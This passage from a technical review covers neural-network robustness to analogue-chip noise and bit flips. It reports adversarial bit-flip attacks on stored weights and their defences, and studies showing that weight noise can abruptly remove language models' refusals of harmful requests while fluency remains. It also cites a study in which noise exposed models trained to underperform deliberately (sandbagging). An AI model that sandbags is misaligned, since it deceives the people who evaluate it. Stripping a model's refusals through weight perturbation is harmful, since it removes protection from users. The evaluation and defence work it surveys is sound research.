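Average error was a poor indicator of the largest errors in these simulations. When Roy and colleagues made the tolerances eight times as wide, the average error rose by at most 75%, while the largest error found by search rose by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1. Fine-tuning on a mixture of random devices and devices found by search worked best. It lowered the largest error found by search by 13 to 44%, depending on the task, compared with fine-tuning on random devices alone, and did not reduce accuracy on a perfect device.

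### Guarantees

A search shows only that accuracy can fall at least so far. A guarantee needs a limit that no permitted error can exceed. Tsai and colleagues derive one for the margin, which is the lead of the top class over the runner-up. If every weight in the last layer moves by at most ε, the margin falls by at most

2ε × (sum of the absolute inputs to that layer)

With ε = 0.01 and inputs that add up to 50, the margin can fall by at most 1, so an answer with a margin of 1.5 is safe. For an error in an earlier layer, the sizes of the later layers also multiply this limit, so it soon becomes too loose to be useful in a deep network.

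They added this limit to the training loss, along with a penalty on large weights. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, this roughly doubled accuracy under searched errors compared with ordinary training, averaged over a range of error sizes. Training directly on searched errors did not work well for them, but it almost completely protected Yan and colleagues' LeNet. The two groups used different networks and searches, so the method may be sensitive to such details.

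Roy and colleagues also tried to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the error. This limit was at most 9% above the largest error they had found when the tolerances were 0.5% of normal, but it was more than 600 million times too large at the full tolerances.

### Random and deliberate bit flips

Running a chip's memory at a lower voltage saves energy but flips some of the stored bits. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million 8-bit weights to tolerate these flips by flipping random bits during training. When 1% of the bits flipped, a rate that would save about 30% of the memory's energy, the test error was 32.1% for a carefully rounded network, 8.9% with weight clipping, and 7.4% with clipping and bit-error training. Setting the clipping limit separately for each layer reduced the error to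 6.4%. The standard deviation of the test error across 50 random patterns of flips fell from 6 percentage points to 0.2.

Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit of clipping to redundancy. Training favors confident answers, which need large outputs, and a network with small weights can produce large outputs only by using many weights together. To test this, they trained a clipped network with less confident targets, and its error under 1% bit flips rose from 13.1% to 29.4%.

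The bit flips have to change during training, as injected Gaussian noise does. A network trained on one fixed pattern of flips had an error of 7.4% with that pattern and 61.6% with random patterns at the same flip rate. Training with random flips also worked for bit errors recorded from two real chips, even though one chip's errors lined up along columns. The best network's error there was between 5.3% and 7.6%.

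Someone who tampers with the memory can choose which bits to flip. Stutz and colleagues searched for the most harmful flips and reported the worst result from 80 attempts. The table shows test error on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90% error.

| Chosen flips | Careful rounding only | With clipping | With clipping and random flips in training | With clipping and chosen flips in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
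| 160 | 91.2% | 20.5% | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| 320 | 91.2% | 60.8% | 33.9% | 26.2% |
| 480 | 91.2% | 79.1% | 54.2% | 55.1% |
| 640 | 91.2% | 83.9% | 80.4% | 77.4% |

The undefended network still classified 68% of images correctly after about 440,000 random flips, but 160 chosen flips made it useless. Training with random flips protects fairly well against small attacks, probably because it exposed the network to about 880,000 flips at a time. This protection weakens quickly as the number of chosen flips grows. On Tiny ImageNet, 240 chosen flips pushed the error above 96% with every defence.

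Each defence therefore suits particular threats.

| Threat | Suitable defence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent analogue errors | Noise-injection training, or a layout that reduces the noise | A few unusually bad chips |
| Drift and temperature shifts shared by many cells | Recalibration | Differences between cells |
| Random bit flips | Clipping and bit-error training, or error-correcting codes | More flips than planned for |
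| Deliberate changes | Checking that the weights are unaltered, and restricting access to the chip | Changes that the checks miss |

A cryptographic checksum reveals any change to digitally stored weights, but it doesn't work for inexact analogue values.

### Refusals and instructions under noise

Developers train language models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, usually after the general training that gives the models most of their knowledge. Noise could in principle damage the behavior learned in this later training without lowering benchmark scores.

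Büchel and colleagues tested both behaviours on their analog foundation models. IFEval measures how often a model follows every instruction in a prompt. XSTest contains harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten simulated programmings of the chip.

| Model | Follows all instructions | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
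|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, no noise | 51.9% | 82.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-3-mini, with noise | 44.8 ± 3.4% | 73.3 ± 6.7% | 11.4 ± 4.4% |
| Phi-3-mini retrained, with noise | 49.8 ± 0.4% | 80.7 ± 2.5% | 16.5 ± 3.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, no noise | 49.5% | 77.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with noise | 37.7 ± 3.7% | 79.1 ± 8.7% | 11.4 ± 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B retrained, with noise | 41.6 ± 2.4% | 87.5 ± 2.4% | 16.7 ± 4.3% |

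Noise made Phi-3-mini refuse fewer requests of every kind, and retraining prevented most of that change. Llama's average refusal rate hardly changed, but the rate varied so much that the model would refuse fewer than 71% of harmful requests on about one chip in six, if the results follow a bell curve. Retraining reduced this variation but made Llama more cautious in general. Even without noise, the retrained model refused twice as many harmless requests as the original.

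The same noise also lowered the two original models' benchmark averages by 8 and 10 points, so these results don't show that safety can fail without a loss of general ability. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing this in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They took four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, and moved the weights in random directions by up to half the size of each layer's weights. Each move is equivalent to one draw of Gaussian noise at a WNR of 6 dB or more. They then gave the models 80 harmful requests and counted refusals by searching the responses for typical refusal phrases.

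Each model kept refusing up to a certain amount of noise and then stopped almost completely, while its general ability declined gradually from the start. Mild noise should therefore lower benchmark scores before it affects refusals. But near the threshold, a little more noise can remove the refusals while hardly changing the benchmark scores. The models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing, so a casual user might not notice the problem.

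Safety tests without noise do not show how close a model is to this threshold. All four models refused at least 97.5% of a larger set of 520 requests, but their tolerance for noise differed, with Llama-3-8B scoring best and Vicuna-7B worst. Peng and colleagues found that three random directions were enough for a stable average, but three are far too few to find the chip on which refusals fail first. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses 100 directions for the same measure, but also averages over them.

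The training method affects this tolerance too. In tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that refusals survived more random noise after its own fine-tuning method than after three others. According to *AsFT* (2025), safety behaviour tolerates large weight changes in some directions but only small ones in others. Tests with random noise may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a deliberate or systematic change.

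Refusals might fail separately from general ability because they depend heavily on certain layers, as *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found in two pairs of models. Models instructed or trained to do badly on tests also provide evidence that a behaviour can fail separately. When Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to such models in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, their scores often rose considerably. The noise seems to have disrupted the deliberate underperformance more than the models' underlying ability.

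Only Büchel and colleagues used the noise of an actual chip design, and they tested just two small models, so we don't yet know whether refusals can fail on a chip that still passes its benchmarks. The sudden drop that Peng and colleagues found is a good reason to test for it.

### Measuring more than the mean

A deployer should first look at how much accuracy varies between chips. Suppose one network averages 91% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another averages 90% with a standard deviation of 1 point. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the worst 1% of chips score below about 79% with the first network and 88% with the second. The second network is the better choice for most products, despite its lower average.

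Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, recommend measuring this 1st percentile directly. They argue that the absolute worst case is too rare to be a practical target, but that a low percentile is stable enough to design for. Their training method for improving this percentile injects Gaussian noise but replaces every draw above a set limit with the limit, because very large draws can dominate training without improving the percentile.

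Estimating a low percentile takes many more draws than estimating an average. Ten simulated programmings have a 10% chance of including one from the worst 1%, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299. For the worst 5%, 59 are enough, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Nuclear engineers use the largest error in 59 random runs as a standard safety limit. Even this test can miss rare failures. Eleven of Roy and colleagues' models passed it for an error limit of 1%, and all 1,000 of their random devices also stayed within the limit, but the search found a permitted device that exceeded it.

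Yan and colleagues suggest testing every chip after programming rather than only a sample. This suits programming noise because a chip keeps the same weight errors until drift or temperature changes them. A test with 1,000 images measures an accuracy of 90% to within about 2 percentage points. The network's confidence is not a reliable substitute for this test. In the worst case found for LeNet, confidence averaged 90% on wrong answers and 47% on right ones.

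Rare inputs need a separate test set. If a type of road sign makes up 0.1% of the test images, misreading every one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. For a language model, the separate tests should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests. Running these tests with somewhat more noise than expected would show whether refusals drop suddenly just above the expected noise level.

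A system can also avoid relying on doubtful answers. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden (2026), in *RACE-AIMC*, simulated a pool of analogue chips that each distort the network differently, and set statistical limits on the error rate of the answers the system accepts. The limits averaged 7.8% and always stayed below the 10% target, while the system answered 71% of inputs directly. These limits apply to the average input, so rare inputs still need testing.
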